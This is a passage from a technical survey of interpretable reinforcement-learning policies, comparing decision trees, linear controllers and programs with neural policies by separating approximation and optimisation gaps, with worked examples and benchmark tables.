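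Copying did far better on lunar lander and Swimmer. Size doesn't seem to explain all of the gap on lunar lander, because the pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206 on the continuous version. A copied policy benefits directly from a good teacher, and on Swimmer the tree matched a very good network, whereas the networks trained alongside SMoSE scored no more than 72.

On Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, the tree earned only about half of the network's return even with 1,024 leaves, and the directly trained controllers did much better. Part of their advantage comes from their form, since a linear controller can vary its force smoothly, while each leaf of the tree outputs a fixed action.

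Direct learning also did better when the network was a poor teacher, as in Vos and Verwer's navigation task. Copying takes little compute once a good network exists, so it makes sense to try it first and to train directly if a copy small enough to read loses too much return.

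## Why does a restricted policy make learning harder?

When a short decision tree earns less than a neural network, there are two possible reasons. Either no tree of that size could do better, or a better one exists and training did not find it. Write π* for the best policy of any form, Π for the policy class and π̂ for the policy that training produces. The lost return is then the sum of two gaps:

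$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi)}_{\text{approximation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation gap}}$$

The approximation gap depends only on the task and the policy class, so even a perfect critic can't reduce it. Using a larger class can reduce it, but gives people more to read. The Hopper's unused experts were a sign of the optimisation gap. A good critic helps with that gap, but even a perfect one may not close it.

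### A goal between two states

Suppose a goal lies between a left state and a right state. A step toward the goal reaches it, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A step away from the goal hits a wall and leaves the program where it was. Episodes start on either side equally often, and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that can tell the two states apart always steps toward the goal, so its return is 1.

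Now restrict the policy to a tree with a single leaf. It has to treat both states alike, and its only adjustable number is the probability p of stepping right. From the left state, the program arrives at once with probability p and otherwise tries again, so V(left) = p + 0.9(1 − p)V(left). Solving this, and the matching equation for the right state, gives

$$V(\text{left}) = \frac{p}{0.1 + 0.9p}, \qquad V(\text{right}) = \frac{1-p}{1 - 0.9p}.$$

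| Probability of stepping right | Return from the left | Return from the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.526 | 0.758 |
| 0.8 | 0.976 | 0.714 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best single-leaf policy is a coin flip, with an approximation gap of 0.09. The best deterministic single-leaf policy, which always steps the same way, has a gap of 0.5. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so an unrestricted policy never needs to randomise. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in 1994 that the best policy may have to randomise when it can't tell all the states apart.

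Hardening can therefore greatly reduce the return even when training has gone well. Suppose training ends with p = 0.51, close to the best possible value. If hardening makes the leaf always take its most probable action, the program always steps right. The return falls from 0.909 to 0.5, and half of all episodes never reach the goal. Silva and colleagues harden leaves in this way, which may explain part of the return their trees lost.

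The best restricted policy also depends on where episodes start. If 90% start on the left, the best p is about 0.81, with a return of 0.95. If more than about 99% start there, always stepping right is best. The best unrestricted policy is the same wherever episodes start, because it can step toward the goal from either side. A designer who trains a readable policy in a simulator should therefore match the simulator's starting states to those in real use. Otherwise, the policy will be optimized for the wrong mix of starting states.

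### Advice the policy cannot follow

For the coin flip, a perfect critic gives a step toward the goal a Q-value of 1 and a step away 0.9 × 0.909, or 0.818. The advantages are +0.091 and −0.091. The critic correctly rates a step right higher in the left state and a step left higher in the right state, but a single leaf has to use the same p in both. Raising p improves the policy in one state and worsens it equally in the other, so the gradient is zero and training stops.

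The identity that explained why copying errors build up can also show what following the advice would be worth. Its general form, the performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford, holds for any two policies π and π′:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The advantages are computed for the old policy π, but the average is over the states and actions of the new policy π′. If π is the coin flip and π′ always steps toward the goal, π′ takes one step with an advantage of 0.091, so the gain is 0.091, which equals the approximation gap.

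The lemma also shows why a restricted policy is harder to improve. An unrestricted policy can choose an action with a non-negative advantage in every state. Every term in the sum is then at least zero, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one, however often it visits each state. Changing a restricted policy usually makes its actions better in some states and worse in others. Whether the change helps overall depends on how often the new policy visits those states, but the training data only show how often the old policy visited them.

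Predicting a new policy's improvement from the old policy's state visits can cause large errors. Suppose the old policy always steps right and the new one is the coin flip. On average, switching to the coin flip loses 0.05 per visit to the left state and gains 0.5 per visit to the right state. The old policy visits the left state once if it starts there, but if it starts on the right it stays forever, which amounts to ten visits after discounting. These counts give a predicted improvement of ½ × (10 × 0.5 − 0.05), or about 2.5, although no policy can earn more than 1. With the coin flip's own visits, about 1.8 to whichever state it starts in, the improvement is 0.41. A KL constraint reduces such errors by keeping the new policy's visits close to the old policy's.

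### Getting stuck although the best policy is available

In the example above, the average return has a single peak at p = 0.5, so gradient ascent finds the best policy from almost any starting value. In other tasks, it can get stuck at a worse policy. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example that also has a left and a right state but no goal. The reward is −1 for each step spent staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and −2 for moving between them. With a discount factor above ½, the best policy is to choose "right" in both states. A single leaf can express this policy, so the approximation gap is zero.

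With a discount factor of 0.9 and equally likely starts, the expected total cost is:

| Probability of choosing right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10.5 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 1 |

If training starts with a probability below about 0.32, every small step toward the best policy raises the cost. Gradient descent therefore moves the probability to 0, where it stays, and the cost is 10.5 instead of 1. This happens even with exact gradients and a perfect critic, so the entire difference in cost is an optimisation gap.

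The critic's values for the policy "always left" explain why learning gets stuck. In the left state, staying has a total cost of 10, and moving right has a cost of 11.9 because the policy would move straight back. In the right state, staying for one more step has a cost of 9.9, and moving left has a cost of 11. Staying therefore has the lower cost in both states. If an unrestricted policy were updated to stay in both, the critic's new values would show that the right state has zero cost. The next update would make the policy move right from the left state too, which is the best policy. The single leaf can represent the first and last of these policies, but not the intermediate one that stays in both states.

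A tree may therefore need more leaves during training than afterward. The same mechanism could explain why Akrour and colleagues' robots learned to walk with ten experts but not with three or four, though nobody has tested this.

Bhandari and Russo identify a condition that rules out such traps, which they call closure under policy improvement. A class is closed if, for every policy π in it, the class also contains a policy π⁺ that takes the best action according to π's own values in every state:

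$$\pi^+(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s.$$

They prove that if the class is closed, every point where the policy gradient vanishes is optimal. The theorem also assumes that the return is differentiable, that the starting states cover every state an optimal policy visits, and that the one-step improvement problem has no suboptimal stationary points. "Optimal" here means as good as the best policy of any form, so both gaps are zero.

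Some readable policy classes are closed for certain tasks. Linear controllers are closed when the next state is a linear function of the state and action and the cost is quadratic. Threshold rules, such as "stop when the offer is above x", are closed for an optimal stopping problem that Bhandari and Russo analyse. Small trees generally are not closed. In the combination lock example, the policy had two leaves, but a tree needed four to represent the best actions under that policy's Q. Closure is sufficient to avoid traps but not necessary, since the coin-flip example lacks closure and has no trap.

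Bhandari and Russo weaken the condition in two ways. If the class can represent the improvements the critic indicates up to a small error, they can bound how far any stopping point falls short of the optimum. If episodes have a fixed number of steps and the policy has separate parameters for each step, the class only has to contain an optimal policy. For a readable policy, this would mean a separate tree for every time step, which is practical only in very short tasks. They also cite concurrent work by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues on how fast policy gradients converge, which mainly covers policies with separate parameters for each state but includes results for a restricted class of log-linear policies.

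### Choosing the leaves' actions is already hard

A policy is memoryless if its action depends only on the current observation. Memory can help in a task with hidden information, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In the goal example, a program that stored its last step could go right and then left, for a return of 0.95.

Small trees create the same situation even in tasks where nothing is hidden. The tree receives the full state, but each leaf's action can depend only on which leaf the state reached. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows that algorithms which train trees directly for a trade-off between reward and readability can be seen as training policies for POMDPs. The paper gives this as part of the reason such training is often hard.

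Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. A similar construction shows why, using a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z". Each episode picks a clause at random and presents its three variables one after another. The program sets each variable to true or false, and earns 1 as soon as the clause becomes true. This is trivial for a program that can see the whole clause.

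If the policy is a tree that has one leaf per variable and doesn't test which clause is active, each leaf has to use the same setting in every clause. Without discounting, the return is then the share of clauses that one assignment makes true. An algorithm that always found the best leaves would determine whether any assignment satisfies the whole formula, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Randomising the leaves doesn't help, because each variable appears at most once in an episode. The return therefore changes linearly with each leaf's probability, so either 0 or 1 is at least as good as any value in between.

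In this construction, the tests are fixed and only the actions in the leaves must be chosen. Choosing the tests too adds another hard problem. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete, so practical tree-learning algorithms use heuristics. These hardness results apply to the worst case, and particular control tasks can be much easier.

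### Building a tree one action at a time

*Iterative Bounding MDPs*, by Topin, Milani and colleagues, handles the discrete choices in a tree differently, by making each test an action that the program can take. An ordinary neural network can then learn the policy, which is restricted by limiting what the network can see.

An iterative bounding MDP (IBMDP) is built on top of the original task, with every measurement scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its parts are:

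- **State.** The original state, plus a lower and an upper bound for each measurement. The bounds start at 0 and 1 and record what the tests so far have established.
- **Actions.** The original actions, plus tests. A test names a measurement and a threshold within its current bounds.
- **Transitions.** A test leaves the original state alone and tightens one bound. An original action changes the state as usual and resets all the bounds.
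- **Rewards.** An original action earns its usual reward. Each test earns a fixed amount ζ, normally a small penalty.

Suppose the left state of the goal example is at position 0.25 and the right state at 0.75. An episode starts in the left state, with bounds of 0 and 1. The program compares the position with 0.5 and, since 0.25 is lower, reduces the upper bound to 0.5. It then steps right and reaches the goal. From the right state, the same comparison would raise the lower bound to 0.5, and the program would step left.

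The policy network receives only the bounds, not the position. The bounds 0 and 1 correspond to the root of a tree, and each tighter set of bounds corresponds to a node further down. To extract the tree, a procedure starts by giving the network the root's bounds. If the network chooses a test, the procedure adds a split and repeats this step for both outcomes. If the network chooses an original action, the procedure adds a leaf. The tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly if the network always makes the same choice for the same bounds.

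Requiring a deterministic policy can conflict with training, which uses random actions. Suppose a test reduces the return by 0.2 and adds no discounting. A tree with one test then scores 0.8, and a single deterministic leaf scores 0.5. But a coin flip without a test scores 0.909, so training that maximises the return of a randomised policy favours the coin flip. Making that policy deterministic lowers its return to 0.5, which is less than the 0.8 from the tree with one test.

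Topin and colleagues give the critic the full state, including the position. The bounds return to 0 and 1 after every original action, so a critic given only the bounds would assign the same value to every situation the program could be in next. The critic is used only in training, so the extra information doesn't affect the form of the tree.

They combined this approach, called CUSTARD, with three learning algorithms and compared it with VIPER over 50 trials per task. In cart-pole, the maximum return was 200, and the trees for this task could have at most two levels of tests. In the second task, the program made items that may require other items first, and the best return was −4. In the third, it changed lanes to avoid potholes, and the best return was 50.

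| Method | Cart-pole | Items (depth) | Potholes (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, copying a deep Q-network | 200 | −4.00 (5.7) | 46.3 (6.0) |
| VIPER, copying a policy from backward induction | 200 | −4.00 (6.0) | 46.3 (9.2) |
| CUSTARD with a deep Q-network | 198.7 | −4.08 (4.3) | 46.9 (5.4) |
| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.3 | −4.04 (4.2) | 45.4 (1.0) |
| CUSTARD with episodic control | 200 | −4.00 (3.9) | 49.2 (9.7) |

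CUSTARD's trees for the item task were shallower and achieved almost the same return. The best pothole result came from episodic control, which estimates Q-values from stored experiences rather than with a neural network.

Topin and colleagues also limited the depth of the trees in the pothole task, where one lane has no potholes but earns less per unit travelled. When the tree was too shallow to steer around potholes in the other lanes, CUSTARD used the pothole-free lane, while VIPER still trained its tree to copy its expert and earned less. In this task a small policy needed a different strategy from a large one, though Topin and colleagues designed the task to have that property.

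### Failure on two-level trees

The experiments on CUSTARD did not establish whether it finds the best tree. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) checked this on seven tasks small enough that the best tree was known. Each task has 16 points on a four-by-four grid, and a tree with two levels of tests sorts them perfectly into two classes. A correct label earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A test earns 0.5, less than a correct label, which makes the two-level tree the best policy.

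Neither PPO nor TRPO consistently found the best tree when trained with a full-state critic and a policy given only the bounds, across two learning rates and five runs per task. TRPO's failure is more informative because its update in principle follows the true gradient direction, while PPO's doesn't.

To find the cause, Kohler and colleagues built an exact version of the algorithm. Limiting the tree's depth makes the number of possible bounds finite, so a table can hold the policy and the program can compute Q and the gradient exactly. This version always found the best tree. When they replaced the table of Q-values with a neural network, many, but not all, runs failed. When they replaced the policy table with a network, training settled on poor policies after a few updates. The full-state critic was therefore sound in principle on these tasks, and the errors came from the networks.

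Training often produced a tree with no tests at all. Kohler and colleagues explain that a test is useful only if good actions follow it, and early in training they don't. In the goal example, the program at first steps left or right at random whatever the bounds are, so a test only lowers its total reward. Training therefore makes tests rarer, and the program then has fewer chances to learn to use their results.

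The gradient makes recovery slow. If θ(o, a) is the policy's score for action a at bounds o, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(o,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s:\,O(s)=o} p(s)\,\pi(a\mid o)\,A(s,a).$$

The sum runs over the full states s with these bounds, and p(s) is each state's share of the program's discounted visits. Because of the factor π(a|o), an action with probability 0.01 gets only a hundredth of the gradient its advantage would otherwise produce. The exact algorithm recovered after a long period without progress, but errors in a neural critic can outweigh a gradient this small.

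Kohler and colleagues' remedy is to drop the weights π(a|o) and p(o), the share of visits to the bounds, and add the average advantage A(o, a) directly to the score:

$$\theta_{k+1}(o,a) = \theta_k(o,a) + \alpha\,A(o,a).$$

The scores then accumulate all past advantages, so errors in individual estimates tend to average out. For classification tasks, Kohler and colleagues prove that the gap between the best policy found in K updates and the best tree is at most proportional to 1/√K. On two small datasets, of flowers and wines, this method always scored higher than PPO on the combined measure of accuracy and test rewards. With a reward of 0.8 per test, PPO usually learned to never stop testing.

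The proof relies on the fact that, in classification, the label given to one point doesn't affect which point comes next. The mixture of points behind each set of bounds therefore stays fixed during training, whereas in a control task it changes with the policy. In the goal example, half of the single-leaf policy's discounted visits are to the right state when it flips a coin, but 91% are when it always steps right. An action that is good on average for one mixture may be bad for the other. Kohler and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an algorithm with a similar guarantee for control.

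The table of bounds also grows quickly. With d measurements, p possible thresholds per test and M levels of tests, it has up to (2pd)^M entries. Cart-pole has four measurements, so with nine thresholds and four levels the table has up to about 27 million entries.

### Critics that see more than the actor

Researchers who study partially observable tasks call this design an asymmetric actor-critic because the critic has information the actor lacks. Recent theory helps clarify what this extra information improves and what it leaves unchanged.

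*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares error bounds for a critic that receives the full state and one that receives only the actor's summary of it. The second critic's bound has an extra term for aliasing, which occurs when one summary stands for different situations.

In the goal example, aliasing makes the critic's value estimate wrong. Suppose the single leaf steps right with probability 0.8. The program leaves the right state slowly, so about 75% of its discounted visits are there, and the average return over all visits is 0.781. A critic that receives only the leaf as input and learns from one-step errors settles at 0.845 instead. It uses the same value before and after a failed step, although after a failure the program is more likely to be on the right, where the expected return is lower. A full-state critic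 avoids the error because it learns separate values, 0.976 for the left and 0.714 for the right.

However, a full-state critic can leave a larger regression error. The algorithm that Lambrechts and colleagues study fits the policy's update to the critic's advantages by regression, and a restricted policy can't match advantages that differ between states it treats alike. For the coin flip, the full-state advantages of stepping right are +0.091 and −0.091. The best single number for both is 0, which leaves an error of 0.091. A critic given only the leaf already has an advantage of 0, so the regression leaves no error. Both critics lead to the same correct update here, but the bound for the full-state critic has a larger regression term. The analysis assumes linear critics and a fixed summary, whereas a tree's tests change during training.

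Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extended the theory to critics that receive any extra signal i that depends on the state, even if it reveals only part of it. Write h for the actor's history of observations and actions. Averaging the informed Q-values over the possible signals gives the ordinary ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i\mid h}\big[Q^\pi(h,i,a)\big] = Q^\pi(h,a).$$

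The policy gradient is therefore the same with or without the signal, provided the values are exact. The signal can make training less noisy by reducing the variance of the returns the critic must predict, but it doesn't change where the gradient is zero. In Bhandari and Russo's trap, training would still lead the single leaf to "always left", however much extra information the critic had.

Ebi and colleagues report that, in their experiments, a critic given carefully selected signals matched or outperformed one given the full state, so more information isn't always better in practice. They propose two ways to select signals. One checks for statistical dependence before training, and the other measures afterward how much a signal improved the critic's predictions.

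Designers can limit a tree policy to a few measurements that people understand and still train it with a critic that receives camera images or a simulator's hidden variables. The critic's extra inputs don't by themselves bias the gradient, though the tree may earn a lower return because it lacks them.

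## How much performance is lost in practice?

The usual way to measure the cost of a readable policy is to train a neural policy on the same task and compare the two returns. The difference mixes the approximation gap with the optimisation gap, and it also depends on how well the network learned:

$$J(\text{network}) - J(\text{readable}) = \text{approximation gap} + \text{optimisation gap} - \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\text{network})\big).$$

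A weak network can therefore make a poor tree look good, as in Silva and colleagues' lunar-lander comparison. To measure the approximation gap alone, researchers need problems where they can compute both the best policy of any form and the best readable one. So far, these have been problems with a complete list of states and known transition probabilities.

### Computing the best small tree

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer wrote the search for a tree as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, OMDT, has a variable x(s, a) for the discounted number of times the program takes action a in state s. It maximises the return

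$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to a balance for every state between departures on the left and starts and arrivals on the right:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

With only these constraints, the solution is the best policy of any form. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that pick one test for each node and one action for each leaf, and it requires x(s, a) to be zero unless s reaches a leaf with action a.

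In the example of a goal between two states, a single leaf that always steps right has 0.5 discounted visits to the left state and 5 to the right state. Only visits to the left state earn a reward, so the return is 0.5. OMDT's leaves are deterministic, so it would find a gap of 0.5 rather than the gap of 0.09 for a leaf that chooses by coin flip.

OMDT's solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. When the tree's return reaches the bound, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal. OMDT uses no critic, so its results show how well small trees can perform, but not how well critics train them.

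Vos and Verwer evaluated trees with three levels of tests (at most eight leaves) on 13 problems with 16 to 2,424 states. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any form scores 1. Within two hours, the solver proved its tree optimal on seven problems, taking between 2 seconds and 42 minutes. For comparison, they also trained VIPER trees of the same size with a perfect teacher. On the seven problems where the solver proved its tree optimal, VIPER's shortfall is exactly the sum of the two gaps.

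| Problem | States | Best tree | VIPER's tree | Approximation gap | VIPER's optimisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-dimensional navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 200 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
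| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The approximation gap is at most 0.05 on all seven, and the larger losses come from training. In the XOR problem, the right action depends on two measurements jointly. Algorithms that pick one split at a time, such as the one VIPER uses, do badly on it because no single split looks useful at first.

On the navigation problem, a tree that copies the optimal policy exactly needs 68 tests, but a tree with a different policy earns the same return with seven. A good tree can therefore be much smaller than an exact copy of the optimal policy.

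The approximation gap is less clear on the other six problems because the solver could not prove that OMDT's trees were the best possible. Those trees scored 0.92 on one problem and between 0.43 and 0.70 on the rest. On tic-tac-toe, for example, OMDT's tree scored 0.43 but VIPER found one that scored 0.80, so the approximation gap is at most 0.20.

Vos and Verwer conclude that small problems have no trade-off between performance and interpretability. The seven solved problems support this, apart from small losses on the frozen lake problems. But the problems the solver can finish may also be the ones that suit a small tree, so the result may not extend to the unsolved ones.

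On a frozen lake of 12 × 12 squares, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. VIPER used some of its eight leaves on the right-hand side of the lake, which its teacher often crossed but its own tree never reached. This is the problem described earlier, in which a small policy needs a different route from a large one.

### Larger problems and deeper trees

OMDT's optimization problem grows with the number of states, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into repeated rounds. Each round computes the values V of the current tree, then looks for the tree whose actions have the highest total Q under those values. Once the tree is fixed, each state contributes separately to this total, so the search only has to branch on the tests and leaf actions, and several processors can share the work.

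Each completed round finds the best tree for the previous tree's values, but not necessarily the best tree overall. Xiong and colleagues prove that the rounds reach the optimum if the tree class can represent an optimal policy, but then there is no approximation gap to measure. In the experiments, they also limited each round to five minutes and left about half of the tree's parameters fixed. SPOT's scores are therefore lower bounds on what small trees can achieve.

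The experiments tested each method on nine problems with up to 7,958 states and gave it an hour. The warm start in the table is a tree that OMDT found in five minutes.

| Problem (states) | Levels of tests | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer network (256) | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tiger and antelope (625) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| | 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
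| FireWire protocol (4,093) | 3 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| | 4 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Wireless network (6,825) | 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every tree with three levels can also be written as a tree with four, so the best four-level tree can't be worse. OMDT's drop from 0.99 to 0.38 on the wireless network is therefore entirely due to the search failing to find the best tree. Allowing a larger policy reduces the approximation gap or leaves it unchanged, but it can increase the optimisation gap by more than it reduces the approximation gap.

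With three-level trees, SPOT with a warm start had a higher return than OMDT on only five of the nine problems, so Xiong and colleagues overstate these results when they write that it consistently outperforms OMDT. Some of their percentages are also misleading. For example, a reported gain of 506% is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029. They do not explain how they scaled the returns, so the scores are safer for comparing methods than for judging how far each method is from the optimum.

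SPOT's speed advantage is clearer. One round on the FireWire problem took 11,528 seconds with a standard solver and 16 seconds with SPOT's search on ten processor cores. These times don't cover a whole run.

An approach from formal verification handles much larger problems. The method in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) rules out whole groups of policies at once and uses a logic solver to check whether a candidate policy fits in a small tree. On a problem with 1.5 million states, it made an existing tree 90% smaller and lost only 1% of the optimal performance. The smaller tree may still be too large to read, but the result suggests that much of a large tree can be unnecessary.

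### How return changes with size

For simulated robots, nobody can compute the best small policy, but researchers can vary the permitted size while keeping the training method the same. *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) does this with the HyperCombinator, a policy that picks one linear controller at every step. It resembles SMoSE, except that a neural network with three layers of 1,024 units picks the controller. A person can read each controller but not the reason for switching between them. The results therefore show only the performance lost by having few controllers, and using a readable method to pick them would probably reduce performance further.

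An ordinary neural policy with piecewise-linear units is also a collection of linear controllers. The one Wabartha and Pineau examined on a running task used about 950 different controllers in a 1,000-step episode, whereas the HyperCombinator reuses a fixed set.

Wabartha and Pineau trained policies with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 controllers to make a two-legged robot walk. Four controllers were enough for an average return above 900 out of 1,000. The return tended to rise with the number of controllers. It came close to the neural policy's return with 128 controllers, but fell with 256. A policy with 256 controllers can do anything that one with 128 can, so the fall must come from training or chance.

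So most of the return on this task came from the first few controllers. The pattern was similar on average across 23 control tasks, with ten runs each. After a million steps, the average scaled score was 0.81 with eight controllers, 0.85 with 64, and 0.87 for a neural policy trained by the same algorithm, SAC. With eight controllers, the return was within 3% of the neural policy's on 57% of the tasks.

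The size of the loss also depends on when training stops. On the running task, the HyperCombinator led for about the first million steps before the neural policy overtook it. On two of three tasks with a human-shaped robot, the HyperCombinator led between roughly one and three million steps, but by five million the neural policy had caught up or passed it. Having few controllers may speed up early learning, because each one has to work in many states, but it limits what the policy can eventually do.

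Mazes were harder, since a four-legged robot had to find its way as well as walk. The HyperCombinator needed more training than the neural policy and failed more often, especially with 8 or 16 controllers.

### Do simple policies transfer better?

A policy that earns less reward in training could still be the better choice if it works in new situations. Verma and colleagues tested this in 2018 with their NDPS racing programs. They trained one program and one type of neural policy on the CG-Speedway-1 track and tested both on two other tracks, then repeated the experiment with Aalborg as the training track and two more test tracks. The programs finished on all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on every one.

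The programs were also less affected by faulty sensors. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors failed half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976, even though the program relied heavily on both sensors.

However, the programs also drove more slowly and steered more smoothly than the networks, which makes sharp bends easier whatever form the policy has. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this explanation by training networks to drive more cautiously. If v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line, the reward is

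$$\beta\, v\cos\theta - |v\sin\theta| - v\,|d|.$$

The original experiment had β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues changed it to 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is v(β − |d|), so extra speed increases the reward only while the car is within β of the centre, and halving β halves that distance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Program | Network, β = 1 | Networks, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
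| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 1:41 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:52 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (9 of 13 finished) |
| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | 3:17 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (4 of 4 finished) |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:20 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (4 of 4 finished) |

The times are for one lap. Most of the cautious networks finished on the new tracks, about as fast as the programs or faster. This is good evidence that the reward caused much of the original difference. But the last column counts only the networks that had learned their training track, which were 13 of 30 on CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. The programs transferred in all three of the original runs, so they may still be more reliable.

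The crashes on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen are also weak evidence about transfer, because the same neural algorithm usually crashed on both tracks in Verma and colleagues' later PROPEL study, even when it trained on them.

Rajabpour and colleagues then re-examined two other claims about transfer. The first concerned programs that control a robot called Karel on a small grid and then have to do the same job on a grid of 100 × 100 squares. Neural policies that received the whole grid had failed completely on the large version. Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a simple network the squares around the robot, which were all the programs received, plus the robot's last action. On the large grid, this network had a perfect score on four of the five tasks, compared with two for the programs.

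The second claim concerned leaving a parking space. The programs succeeded from 26% of starting positions in training and 16% in a tighter test space, while the networks succeeded from 86% in training and 18% in the test space. The programs' success rate fell less, mainly because it was already low in training. However, two of the 30 programs solved every test position, and none of the 15 networks did.

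Later work therefore doesn't confirm that simple policies transfer better in general. Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to have a real advantage in tasks that need an algorithm with memory. For mazes with few walls, a language model wrote a search program that worked at any size, while a neural policy with memory failed even on small ones. This result comes from a single run, and the program was written as if it could jump between distant squares during its search. The program was also general-purpose code with a queue, which is very different from a small tree or linear controller.

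### Costs that the return does not show

Two policies with similar returns may have taken very different amounts of work to produce. Training takes a little longer for some readable policies, such as SYMPOL's trees, and much longer for others, such as Akrour and colleagues' policies built from example states. OMDT took 42 minutes to find the best tree for an inventory problem with 101 states, although standard algorithms can efficiently compute an unrestricted policy for such problems.

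Readable policies also tend to need more tuning. Wabartha and Pineau had to discourage uneven use of the controllers, as in SMoSE. They tuned the settings on the running task and needed further changes for the mazes. Verma and colleagues report that NDPS's results are quite sensitive to the program the search starts from. Papers usually report returns for the final settings but not the failed attempts that led to them.

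Results can also vary more between runs. The HyperCombinator's returns varied more than the neural policy's. Wabartha and Pineau attribute this to the layer that picks the controller. SMoSE's results on the Ant task also varied between runs. An engineer who can train many times can keep the best policy, but one who trains only once risks a result much worse than the average.

A lower return can also mean that the policy does something different. Akrour and colleagues' Walker2D robot kept its balance but didn't walk. Suppose a robot earns 1 plus its forward speed for every step it stays upright. Over 1,000 steps, standing still earns 1,000 and walking at a speed of 1 earns 2,000, so a robot that never walks can get half the return of one that does. By contrast, the NDPS programs drive more slowly and smoothly but still complete the lap, and a passenger might prefer their driving.

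### Results across methods

The table collects results for several kinds of readable policy. Higher is better in every row except the one with a lap time.

| Method | Task | Size of policy | Readable policy | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | Cart-pole | 39 nodes on average | 500 | 500 |
| SYMPOL | Lunar lander | At most 255 nodes | −57 | 241 |
| Hardened soft tree (Silva and colleagues) | Lunar lander | At most 32 leaves | −88 | 88 |
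| Copied and pruned tree (Ringer and Tokic) | Lunar lander, continuous | 32 leaves | 206 | 262 |
| DTPO | Pendulum, two actions | At most 16 leaves | −629 | −149 |
| Example states (Akrour and colleagues) | Ant | 40 examples | Well ahead | Behind |
| SMoSE | Hopper | 8 linear controllers | 2,816 | 2,636 |
| SMoSE | Ant | 8 linear controllers | 3,245 | 5,255 |
| NDPS | Aalborg, lap time | Short program | 2:39 | 1:50 |
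| HyperCombinator | 23 control tasks, scaled | 8 linear controllers and a neural router | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The loss ranges from nothing to most of the return, even for the same method. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because each study chose its own neural baseline, and on lunar lander these baselines differ widely. The training algorithm matters too. In Wabartha and Pineau's tests on a running task, an earlier tree method with linear controllers was still below a return of 400 after 15 million steps, while the HyperCombinator reached about 800 after one million. But a neural policy trained with TRPO, the algorithm the tree method uses, also stayed below 400.

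Many of the averages also come from only three or five runs. Most of the tasks are small, and some, such as cart-pole, are too easy to reveal much.

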